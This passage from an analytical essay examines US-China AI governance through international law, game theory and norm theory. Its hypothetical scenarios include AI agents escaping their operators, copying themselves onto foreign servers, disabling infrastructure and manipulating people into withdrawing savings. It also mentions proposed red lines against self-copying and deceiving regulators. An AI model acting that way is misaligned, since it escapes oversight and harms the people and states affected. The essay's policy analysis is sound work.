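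The conference that could have opened negotiations met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, failed to secure negotiations on limiting machines that kill without human control, the Associated Press reported in América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos*. The conference agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028. About 100 countries had backed regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). In October the United States had offered a five-year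 process towards a non-binding text. The American government resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva while, by Bessent's account, agreeing with China in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

On nuclear command, too, states' votes differ from the principles they have endorsed. The 2025 resolution demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI. Biden and Xi's pledge a year earlier covered only the decision to use the weapons. China abstained on the resolution. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, noted that every nuclear-armed state either abstained or voted against. Yet three of the opponents, the United States, Britain and France, had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of the actions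 critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably objected more to the resolution's breadth, or to taking instructions from states without such weapons, than to the principle.

The nuclear-armed states therefore seem to share an expectation without wanting to make it law. States without the weapons cannot make it law for them. In December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over them, but no nuclear power attended the meeting, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The International Court of Justice considered a comparable split in its 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. It held that UN General Assembly resolutions adopted with many votes against and abstentions showed deep concern, but not a general belief that a legal rule existed.

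By late 2026 the agreement of 2024 on civilian AI had weakened too. In November a UN committee approved a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, though Russian outlets gave 42 abstentions. China voted in favour, according to a report from the state agency TASS cited in Nakanune's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Several other opponents had mainly procedural complaints, so the count exaggerates the disagreement over substance. But the United States and China do disagree about the UN's role. At the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, and China's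 ambassador, Fu Cong, called such positions an attempt by some major powers to keep their technological lead through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

### What existing law already covers

Much of international law applies to what a state does, whatever tools it uses. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that the UN Charter, the laws of war and human rights law apply to these weapons. The United States voted against the resolution, but that does not mean it disputes this point. The United States and China both take part in a group of government experts that works by consensus and has discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than ten years. The 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records the group as agreeing that the laws of war apply and that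 humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons.

A commander who sends out an AI-guided drone has the same duties as one who orders an artillery strike. The commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm, and not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules set a standard for the attack but don't require a person to approve each target, and the campaign for a new treaty is largely about that omission.

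Under the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible if its conduct breaches an obligation it owes. The conduct of its armed forces and agencies always counts as its own, including what they do through software. A private company's conduct generally counts only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. If the Chinese military used an AI agent to disable an American power station, China would be responsible. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and disabled a power station in China, the United States would probably not be responsible for the attack itself.

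It might still be answerable for letting the attack continue. The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, with many deaths. The International Court of Justice found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania therefore had a duty to warn approaching ships, even though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. It based the duty partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

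Corfu Channel is the closest precedent in existing law for an AI incident alert. A government that knew an AI system on its territory was attacking hospitals abroad, and neither acted nor gave warning, would be in a position rather like Albania's. But the duty depends on knowledge, and a company may know of an escape days before its government does. States also disagree about whether the duty applies online. In 2015, a UN expert group that included the US and China included a version of it in a list of norms for state conduct in cyberspace, but deliberately made the list voluntary. Britain has since argued that the voluntary label shows there is not yet enough state practice for a binding rule specific to cyberspace.

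Cyber security was also a new field with rival great powers, and states still reached general agreement on norms for it, so newness does not prevent norms. In July 2025 a UN working group on the subject adopted its final report by consensus after five years of meetings, its chair told a General Assembly committee, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. The cyber talks have not produced a set of rules that states accept as law, and AI may well follow the same course.

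### What still has no rule

No treaty or custom obliges a government to test a frontier model before its release, make companies test it, or share the results. The two countries' laws do not establish a common practice that could become such a rule. Biden's executive order called for testing AI systems before deployment, but Trump rescinded it. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for public generative-AI services that can sway opinion, a narrower concern than whether a model can help build a weapon or evade its operators.

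International law has no specific rule on loss of control either. It does not require developers to be able to shut a system down, and it does not define when a system is out of control. The Bletchley declaration recognised that losing control of AI could cause catastrophic harm, but that recognition does not oblige anyone to prevent it. In unofficial talks, scientists from both countries have proposed "red lines" against, for example, systems that copy themselves without permission or deceive regulators. These proposals could become law only if governments took them up.

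On incident notice, Corfu Channel provides only a general duty to warn of a known danger, with no threshold of seriousness, no deadline and no list of what a warning must contain. It also does not cover near misses, such as an agent that escapes and is caught before it does any harm abroad, though these may be the incidents another government would most want to know about. In 2001 the International Law Commission drafted a duty to notify other states of emergencies without delay, but limited it to hazardous activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. That duty would cover a factory explosion near a border but probably not the theft of a powerful model's files.

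### Two rulings on how custom forms

The International Court of Justice considered how quickly custom can form in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by equidistance, which draws the boundary so that every point on it is equally far from the nearest points of each coast. West Germany objected. Its coast curves inwards, so the method gave it a small share. West Germany had never ratified the 1958 convention that contained the method, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance had since become custom and bound all states.

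The Court accepted that a new custom can form in a short time, but only if state practice in that time is "both extensive and virtually uniform", includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects, and shows a general recognition that a legal obligation is involved. Denmark and the Netherlands failed to show this. They cited about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance, but more than half of the states concerned were or soon became parties to the convention, so they were presumably only applying it. The others might have chosen the method for convenience.

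For AI, the condition about specially affected states is the hard one to meet. For rules on the most advanced models, the United States and China belong to that group as clearly as any country. Even if some 160 states vote for limits on autonomous weapons every year, a general custom will be very hard to establish while one of the two leading powers votes against them and the other abstains.

Right of Passage over Indian Territory, decided in 1960, concerned custom between two states. Portugal held Daman, on India's west coast, and two small inland enclaves that it could reach only by crossing Indian territory. In 1954 India stopped the crossings during unrest in the enclaves. Portugal claimed a right of passage based partly on long practice, and India replied that two states were too few to form a custom. The Court found that long practice could create rights and duties between two states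 if both accepted it as regulating their relations.

The Court found that Portugal had a right of passage for private persons, civil officials and ordinary goods, subject to India's regulation, because they had crossed freely for more than 125 years under British rule and then under independent India. It found no such right for troops, armed police and weapons because, although they had crossed many times, they had always needed permission from the British or Indian authorities. The Court also found that India had not broken its obligations in 1954, because its power to regulate the traffic allowed it to suspend passage in the tense conditions at the time.

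### Whether US-China practice could become custom

Under Right of Passage, the US and China could form a custom on AI without the support of any other state, including Russia and the 164 states that voted for the autonomous-weapons resolution.

The United States and China have so far established very little practice beyond the talks themselves and the human-control pledges. Both presumably keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, but each has strong military reasons to do so anyway, and outsiders cannot see inside either system, so their restraint is poor evidence of a legal duty. Neither government is publicly known to have sent an incident alert through the new channel.

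Once it does, the distinction between free passage and passage by permission will matter. Suppose Washington sends Beijing an alert about an escaped agent and describes it as a courtesy. Twenty such alerts would resemble the armed police crossings, which happened regularly but only with permission, and so gave Portugal no right to further crossings. Legal advisers know this, and a government that wants to avoid an obligation can attach the same disclaimer every time. Serious incidents may also be rare, at least those a government would admit to, so a practice made up only of emergency alerts could take decades to become consistent. Routine notices, for example before a large test, would build a record faster.

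The most telling evidence might come from a failure to warn. Suppose a Chinese system did damage in the United States and Beijing had kept quiet about it. The United States would be treating the alert as a political promise if it complained only that China had ignored an understanding between the presidents. But if it accused China of violating international law, that would be evidence that it considered such alerts obligatory, and China could cite the accusation the next time an American system caused trouble.

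## The view that mutual interest is enough

People who think mutual interest is enough see no reason to wait for a custom on AI to form between the United States and China, which could take decades. In their view, a government can rely on a rival to keep an arrangement when the rival clearly does better by keeping it than by breaking it. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Washington has a national security interest in cooperating with Beijing on AI even if it does not trust Beijing, share its frontier models or slow its own development.

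### Shared danger

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case from the Chinese side. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that AI risks cross borders, so the two governments should look for areas where cooperation would benefit both. One such area is preventing accidents from being mistaken for attacks. If an AI system in one country fails and does damage in the other, the victim may retaliate before anyone finds out what happened. Distrust makes that mistake more likely, which increases both governments' need for a fast way to explain an accident. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

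MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, give Washington two selfish reasons to care about AI safety in China. First, a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing could disrupt the rest of the world roughly as the COVID pandemic did. Second, one risk evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models do. A terrorist could use such a model against Americans, so Washington gains when the Chinese developer fixes the flaw, even though this also improves a rival's product. Yicai Global's opinion article *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) goes further and treats growing rivalry as a reason to cooperate more on shared risks.

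Shared danger is a good argument that both countries would gain from cooperating, but a weaker one that either will do its part when that requires a sacrifice. Xiao partly concedes this, writing that official progress probably depends on a minimum of mutual confidence and advising both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. In November, Washington tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi met Trump anyway. Mutual interest may therefore survive more provocation than Xiao expected, although the presidents also had a trade truce to discuss and would probably have met without AI on the agenda.

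### Whether custom was ever more than interest

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner give reasons to doubt that the lack of custom is a serious handicap. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they argue that international law results from states pursuing their interests and does not make states act against those interests. They had already applied this idea to custom in *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), which examines four traditional areas: neutrality in war, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships at sea, and how far a state's authority extends from its coast.

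Goldsmith and Posner concluded that most supposed rules of custom in the areas they studied reflected "pure coincidence of interest". Navies, for example, often left coastal fishing boats alone in wartime. They had little to gain from seizing the boats and usually had better uses for their warships, but lawyers came to describe this restraint as a legal duty. Goldsmith and Posner attributed the remaining rules either to repeated dealings between two states, in which each held back because the other could retaliate, or to a strong state forcing a weaker one to comply.

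If they are right, AI's lack of custom matters less than it seems, because interest produced most of the cooperation in the older fields too. Their theory also suits the US-China relationship. They doubt that large groups of states sustain cooperation through custom, but they accept that two states can cooperate when each can punish the other, and the United States and China have many ways to do so.

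The theory is less reassuring than it first appears. Where interests coincide, each state does what it would have done anyway, so the agreement makes nobody safer. Goldsmith and Posner are fairly pessimistic about the harder cases, in which a government would behave differently without the agreement. Some critics who also assume that states act rationally in their own interest reject the sharp distinction between interest and law. They argue that if breaking a recognised rule damages a state's reputation, the rule has changed what is in that state's interest.

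### Rivals who coordinate without trust

Goldsmith and Posner try to explain why states keep to a practice, while the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how rivals settle on one. Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because the two sides almost always share an interest in avoiding some outcomes. To him, winning meant gaining by one's own values, which a state can do without the other side losing. In an essay from the same year, *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, he added that working with a potential enemy to prevent surprise attacks could improve a country's military position without requiring it to give up on military strength.

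Schelling was especially interested in what people do when they cannot negotiate. He asked a small and, by his own account, unscientific sample where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if no time or place had been agreed. Most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Both answers were conspicuous, and people expected others to notice them too, though neither was better on its merits than the alternatives. Such an answer is now called a focal point.

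Focal points also worked when the players' interests conflicted. In one of his problems, two commanders each wanted as much territory as possible but also to avoid a fight, and each had to choose a line without consulting the other. Most players chose the river on the map. The 15 who did not drew 14 different lines, so almost any two of them would have clashed. A commander who disliked the river as a boundary still did better by accepting it, because it was the only line each could expect the other to choose.

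Schelling thought real limits on war worked in much the same way. In a later passage, reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he discusses why the armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. The European participants had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned its use, but he thought the treaty only gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose to. They kept it because each could answer gas with gas. It helped that "no gas" was a simple limit, since a rule allowing some gas would have raised many questions about how much, where and against whom.

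Biden and Xi's 2024 nuclear pledge resembles "no gas", since either a human decides to launch a nuclear weapon or a machine does. The 2026 understanding about "major military actions" is closer to "some gas", because the two governments could disagree about which actions are major. Schelling also noticed that precedent influences negotiators far more than its legal force would explain. That may be why the presidents returned to the subject of human control in 2026. Their countries had already agreed on it for one kind of weapon, so extending it to others was an obvious step.

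In his examples, each side could easily observe what the other did. Both armies could see the river, and soldiers would know if the enemy used gas. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, a political science article, defines tacit bargaining as influencing another state's policy through one's own behaviour instead of through diplomatic exchanges. It works best when the other side can observe the behaviour. That is harder with AI, because Beijing cannot easily observe whether an American officer or a computer approved an order.

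### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Whether mutual interest is enough depends on what a government could gain by breaking the arrangement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, describes how international relations scholars have sorted issues such as trade and arms control into simple games according to this potential gain. In a coordination problem, no one gains by departing from the agreed practice. Drivers, for example, care much less about which side of the road they use than about all using the same one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if neither does.

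Incident warnings are mostly a coordination problem. The two governments need to agree on which offices will send and receive alerts, what language they will use, and what information the alerts will include. Neither gains by sending alerts to an unstaffed office. If an accident does damage in the other country, the government responsible also has a selfish reason to be honest about it, because silence might make the accident look like an attack.

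That reason no longer applies if the accident is still hidden, because a warning would then mainly expose the sender's weaknesses. Each government would like to receive such warnings without sending any, which makes this part of the arrangement a prisoner's dilemma. The channel will therefore probably work better for visible accidents than for near misses.

Limits on development are a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries agreed not to train models above a certain level of capability, each could gain a lead by continuing in secret. Trump's position in September fit this distinction. He accepted the incident channel, which required little of him, but rejected limits that might have lost the United States its lead. When the two governments announced the channel, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set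 up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open up American AI to China.

Trump's remarks may even describe Deadlock, a harder case than a prisoner's dilemma. In Deadlock, at least one side would rather compete than have both sides hold back, even if it were certain the other would comply. If he sees AI development this way, better enforcement would not change his mind.

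The human-control pledges fall between warnings and development limits. Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, on such a commitment in early 2024, before Biden and Xi made the nuclear pledge. "It's not a huge sacrifice", he said. No president gains much by letting a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, so the pledge is close to a pure coincidence of interest in Goldsmith and Posner's sense.

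Bessent made a similar claim about the wider understanding reached in Shenzhen. He said that agreeing not to begin any major military operation without human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. This is plausible for the decision to begin an operation, which leaders usually have time to consider. But he said the understanding also covered human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, and this broader part is much harder to separate from competition. China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Once fighting has started, a side that waits for a person to approve each decision could lose the battle, so each side would be tempted to stop waiting.

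### When restraint pays in a prisoner's dilemma

Both sides usually cheat in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. If the game is repeated, both can keep cooperating, because a government that cheats may lose the other's cooperation later. A simple model gives the conditions under which that threat is enough to prevent cheating.

Suppose the two governments have agreed to limit some kind of AI development and must choose each year whether to comply. If both comply, each gets a payoff of R = 3. A government that cheats without being detected gets T = 5. If the agreement collapses into open rivalry, each gets P = 1. The units are arbitrary, and only the gaps between the numbers matter.

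The model also needs d, the weight a government places on the next round compared with the present one. If d = 0.8, a payoff next year counts for 80 per cent of the same payoff now, and one the year after for 64 per cent. It also needs q, the chance per round that the other side catches a cheat. Once a cheat is caught, both governments compete openly and get P in every later round.

A government deciding whether to cheat for one round can then reason as follows.

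1. Cheating brings an immediate gain of T − R, which is 5 − 3 = 2.
2. Being caught costs R − P in every later round, which is 3 − 1 = 2 a year. The weights on those later years are d, d², d³ and so on, and they add up to d/(1 − d). With d = 0.8 the sum is 4, so the total cost of being caught is 4 × 2 = 8.
3. The government is caught only with probability q, so the expected cost is 8q.
4. Holding back is at least as good as cheating if the expected cost is at least as large as the gain. Here 8q must be at least 2, so q must be at least 0.25.

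In general, restraint holds if dq/(1 − d) is at least (T − R)/(R − P). The condition is the same for a government that plans to cheat for several years. If it gets away with cheating one year, it faces the same choice with the same odds the next, so cheating for several years isn't worthwhile unless cheating for one year is.

With d = 0.6, the weights on later years add up to only 1.5. Being caught then means a loss of 3, so q must be at least 2/3, or about 0.67. The table shows how the minimum q changes with the other numbers when R stays at 3.

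| Situation | d | T | P | Minimum q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Future counts for less | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Future counts for half | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger prize for cheating | 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rivalry seems less dangerous | 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rivalry seems more dangerous | 0.8 | 5 | −1 | 0.125 |

If patience (d) is below 0.5 in the starting case, even certain detection does not deter cheating, and if there is no chance of detection (q), no amount of patience is enough. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said in September that the United States could not verify whether China kept any commitment on AI, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right, q is close to zero for development limits, and interest alone cannot sustain them. With q = 0.05, for example, d would have to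 be at least 0.95. Anyone who thinks interest is enough for such limits therefore has to show that inspectors or intelligence agencies can detect violations more reliably than Sacks believes.

Xiao's argument about shared danger applies to the last row. The worse both governments expect an unrestrained race to be, the more they lose if the agreement collapses, and the less likely detection has to be for the agreement to hold. A government might even come to think that secret development was too dangerous for itself. T would then fall below R, and the prisoner's dilemma would become what Fearon and others call a Stag Hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will.

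### If the race could soon be over

The weight d reflects both a government's patience and how likely it thinks another round is. If one country gains a permanent lead, the other can no longer punish it by returning to open rivalry, so the threat that supported the agreement is gone.

Suppose a government's patience alone would give d = 0.8, but it thinks there is a one in four chance each year that somebody will win the race permanently. The next round then counts for 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the minimum q rises from 0.25 to 0.67. The belief probably also raises T, because if secret work might decide the race, the gain from cheating includes a chance of winning it. With both changes, restraint may be impossible however likely detection is.

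Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", the Associated Press reported. If he means that the lead will be permanent, he has little reason to value later rounds. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that American AI companies think AI may soon improve itself so quickly that humans lose control of the process, whereas Chinese companies think that moment is a long way off, and Chinese policymakers seem to agree.

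Beijing may therefore put more weight on future rounds than Washington does, but that does not necessarily make it more willing to accept limits. A government that thinks the danger is distant also has less to fear from open rivalry for now, so P is higher and the minimum q rises. Chan himself asks why China would agree to slow down if it sees no imminent crisis. The condition must be met for both governments for the agreement to hold, so the amount of detection needed depends on the one with the weaker reason to comply.

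### What the model leaves out

In the model, nobody is ever accused falsely. Real governments have to interpret incomplete evidence. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, lists imperfect intelligence, errors of interpretation and problems of control among the sources of uncertainty that complicate arms races. Control is especially difficult with AI because private companies build most of the leading models. A company could exceed a limit without its government knowing, and the other side might reasonably conclude that the government had cheated.

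If punishment is permanent, one such mistake ends the agreement. With a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation each year, the agreement would more likely than not collapse within 14 years even if neither side ever cheated. Governments could reduce this risk by punishing a first offence with a short suspension, but a cheat would then lose less if caught, so deterrence would require a higher chance of detection. Governments also probably would not carry out a permanent punishment, since both would gain by resuming the agreement, and a potential cheat would know that.

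The model also starts with an agreement already in place. Fearon points out that governments have more reason to hold out for favourable terms when they expect an arrangement to last. A high d therefore makes a limit easier to enforce but can make it harder to negotiate. A freeze on AI at today's levels would preserve the American lead, so China would presumably want to catch up first. Each side might wait a long time for the other to give way.

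Even when the condition is satisfied, lasting mutual restraint is only one possible result. If each government expects the other to race, racing is the best response for both, and they can keep racing indefinitely. Restraint therefore also requires each government to expect it of the other, and Schelling's focal points are one account of how those expectations might form.

### When interests change

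One objection is that interests change, and a policy that depends on them will change too. For example, a country that falls behind in AI may welcome limits it would reject if it were ahead.

People who think mutual interest is enough can reply that norms change too. They can cite the American reversal on autonomous weapons at the UN and both countries' retreat from the military AI summits. Anyone who had used the earlier texts to predict the two governments' behavior would soon have been wrong.

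Changing interests can also bring rivals together. Trump revived the official talks in 2026, even though he disliked regulation and no new norm had emerged between the two countries since the talks stopped. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged him to revive them because of the risks exposed by Anthropic's model Mythos, and Bessent's remarks at the time suggest that the administration shared their concern.

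This is a fair reply to anyone who treats norms as a permanent foundation, but it doesn't make mutual interest any more stable. It also leaves out that a change in a government's interests can be harder to detect than a change in its support for a norm. When the United States reversed its votes at the UN, other governments could see the change and respond. A government that secretly decides an AI limit no longer serves its interests can keep endorsing the limit in public while violating it.

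The risk is much smaller for arrangements with a wide margin. An emergency line is easy to keep open, so either government's interest in it could fall a long way before it had reason to close the line. A limit on development could have almost no margin. In the model's starting case, a 30 per cent chance of detection is enough to sustain restraint when d is 0.8. If one government's d slips to 0.75, perhaps because a new AI model leads it to expect the race to end sooner, the minimum rises to 33 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance is no longer enough to deter it from cheating.

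## The view that interest fails without shared norms

The threat of punishment can keep two governments to an agreement only if both know what counts as breaking it. In the repeated game, a government either complies or cheats, and nobody disputes which it did. Scholars who emphasise norms think that real agreements are rarely so clear and that interest alone cannot make them clearer.

Scholars who think interest fails without shared norms don't deny that governments pursue their interests. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) points out that following a norm is often in a state's own interest. The strongest case for norms, which draws on several authors, is that interest gives two rivals a reason to cooperate but leaves too much undecided for the cooperation to last. Shared norms are supposed to supply common meanings, a way to judge conduct that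 nobody foresaw, continuity when leaders change, and a standard that other countries and the public can apply.

### Common meanings

Suppose an American company's AI agent copies itself onto a server in Shanghai, and the company deletes the copy within an hour. The agent does no damage, so Washington decides the event is too minor to fall under its promise to alert Beijing. Beijing finds out a month later, concludes that Washington broke the promise, and now has a reason to withhold its own next warning. Making cooperation more valuable would not have prevented the quarrel, because Washington did not think it was cheating.

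This could easily happen under the September agreement, which does not define an incident.

The pledge on military AI is also unclear about which actions are major and what counts as a human making the decision. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision, but many people would say that the computer made it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Both armed forces could do so while sincerely claiming to keep the pledge.

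According to Finnemore and Sikkink, most new norms have to become part of specific international rules and organisations before they spread widely. This helps settle what violates the norm and how states will respond. Rules on chemical and biological weapons, for example, helped states coordinate sanctions and inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

A sceptic could answer that the two governments need better drafting, not norms, because they could agree on a list of incidents purely out of interest, as companies do in contracts. This works well for anything the drafters can specify in advance, such as a threshold of financial damage. It works less well if the two sides want the talks for different purposes, because they will disagree about what belongs on the list.

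### What "governance" and "dialogue" mean to each side

In *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, published by Project Syndicate in 2024, Karman Lucero of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center argued that the United States and China came to the Geneva talks that May with starkly different ideas of what "AI governance" means and what an "AI dialogue" is for.

In the United States, governance mostly consisted of separate regulators dealing with specific harms, as the Food and Drug Administration does with AI in medical products. Lucero attributed this partly to a wish to support innovation and partly to legal limits on federal power over private companies. China also spread regulation across sectors, but its only binding national rules on AI at the time came from the internet regulator and mainly controlled content, for instance by requiring language models to conform to "socialist values".

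The delegations reflected the two governments' different priorities. Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side, and they wanted to discuss particular dangers separately from the rest of the relationship. China's delegation came under the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Lucero wrote that Beijing saw the talks as primarily about US-China relations and only secondarily about AI. The Chinese side refused to set export controls aside. Many Chinese experts thought the controls were already hurting their industry, while the risks the Americans raised seemed to them abstract or distant.

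Some of Lucero's description no longer fits. Bessent, who led the American side in 2026, is responsible for relations with China in general, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His department and the National Security Council also wrote the November rule on remote access to chips. The Americans have therefore moved towards the Chinese way of organising the talks, even though Bessent kept chip controls out of the New York discussion. A source also told Reuters in July that China wanted technical talks, not political ones, the reverse of what Lucero described.

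The two sides' views of the danger have also moved closer. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. It concludes that recognition of these risks is "no longer one-sided". One laboratory's tests are better evidence of what Chinese researchers think than of what the Communist Party leadership thinks, but they weaken the claim that only Americans take these risks seriously.

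Lucero's point about purpose has held up better. In November 2026, Bessent was talking about model testing and incident warnings, while China Daily was still complaining about export controls. But Beijing evidently did not make removing those controls a condition for talks.

Lucero recommended several narrow bargains, each on a specific problem and prepared through Track Two talks, rather than concluding that cooperation would fail. His evidence is a good reason to expect little from a broad dialogue with no agreed purpose, but it is a weaker argument against a narrow deal that serves both sides.

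### Conduct nobody foresaw

Even two governments with the same purpose cannot list every incident in advance. Suppose they define an incident as unauthorised access to a computer system, and a Chinese company's AI agent escapes its operators' control and persuades thousands of Americans to withdraw their savings from a bank. The agent used only public messaging services, so the definition does not cover what it did. If both governments accepted a norm of warning each other about known dangers, they could work out that Beijing should send an alert. Without that norm, Beijing could say that it had kept to the wording of the agreement.

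Governments and lawyers extend old norms to new cases. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the political scientist Richard Price, who found that the older prohibition on poison helped sustain the prohibition on chemical weapons. But they add that such connections are often not obvious and that a norm's supporters have to make them persuasive. Officials could compare the bank case to an industrial accident or to economic warfare, and the choice would largely determine their response. A shared norm would give them a starting point, but they might still disagree about what it implied.

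### When leaders change

An arrangement based on interest depends on how the people in office judge that interest, and their successors may judge it differently. Norms are supposed to be less vulnerable to a change of leaders. Finnemore and Sikkink describe norms so widely accepted that governments follow them almost automatically. Few people now debate, for example, whether medical personnel should have immunity in war. Professional training helps produce this effect, and trained officers and civil servants usually stay when a president leaves.

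The statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" has lasted through many changes of leader. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued it in 1985, and the five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Trump, Xi and Putin then repeated it in Shenzhen. The AI pledge from the same trip has no agreed wording for Trump's successor to repeat.

Repeating a sentence is easy, however. Less than two months after the 2022 statement, Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on heightened alert during the invasion of Ukraine. The sentence has outlasted the leaders who first agreed on it, but its survival doesn't show how much it restrains anyone.

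### Other countries and the public

The incident channel is an arrangement between the US and Chinese governments. If China kept quiet about an escaped AI agent that later damaged hospitals in Japan, Japan could complain about the damage, but it could not say that China had broken a promise to it. If countries generally expected a warning in such cases, Japan and the press would have a standard to cite.

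Finnemore and Sikkink think governments respond to this kind of criticism partly because it can weaken their standing at home, where citizens compare them with other governments. Leaders also want others to think well of them. A government that breaks a norm therefore tends to explain itself, and the explanation is evidence that the norm exists. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a norm against them.

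The American law professor Andrew Guzman reached a similar conclusion without assuming that leaders care about approval. In *How International Law Works* (2008), he treated states as rational and self-interested, as Goldsmith and Posner had. He argued that a state has three selfish reasons to keep a legal commitment: the other side may stop complying, it may retaliate, and other states may stop trusting the offender's promises. States will offer more in return for a promise they believe, so a state that breaks one agreement may get worse terms in the next, even from a different partner.

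Guzman thought a state risks more of its reputation on a treaty than on a looser promise, and that this makes treaties more credible and more damaging to break. In the starting case of the repeated game, a government caught cheating loses 8 units. If it also lost 4 units' worth of other countries' trust, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 25 to about 17 per cent.

A government's reputation suffers only if other states discover a violation and agree that it was one. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, so a government that hid an AI accident might still be trusted as a trading partner. Guzman himself expected reputation to matter least where the stakes are highest, as in arms control. His argument therefore applies better to incident warnings than to limits on development. It gives only modest support to the governments'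 2026 statements on AI, because neither government presented them as legal commitments.

### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. Campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", first persuade some states to adopt it. Once enough states have done so, others imitate them in a "norm cascade". Eventually people take the norm for granted, though many norms never reach this stage.

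The turning point rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those existing at the time, and another 48 adopted it in the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. It had the support of 60 states by May 1997 and 124 by that December.

More than 160 states vote at the UN for limits on autonomous weapons, so by numbers alone these limits passed the tipping point long ago. But Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states are critical, meaning that a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The norm against land mines spread without the United States and still made many countries safer, but a norm on testing frontier models would achieve far less without the United States and China.

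Campaigners can also change what a government thinks its interests are. Henry Dunant, who helped found the Red Cross in the nineteenth century, wanted armies to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. The Red Cross had to persuade commanders that they could protect the wounded and still win. If campaigners on AI did the same, it would be hard to say whether interest or a norm had produced the result.

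### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

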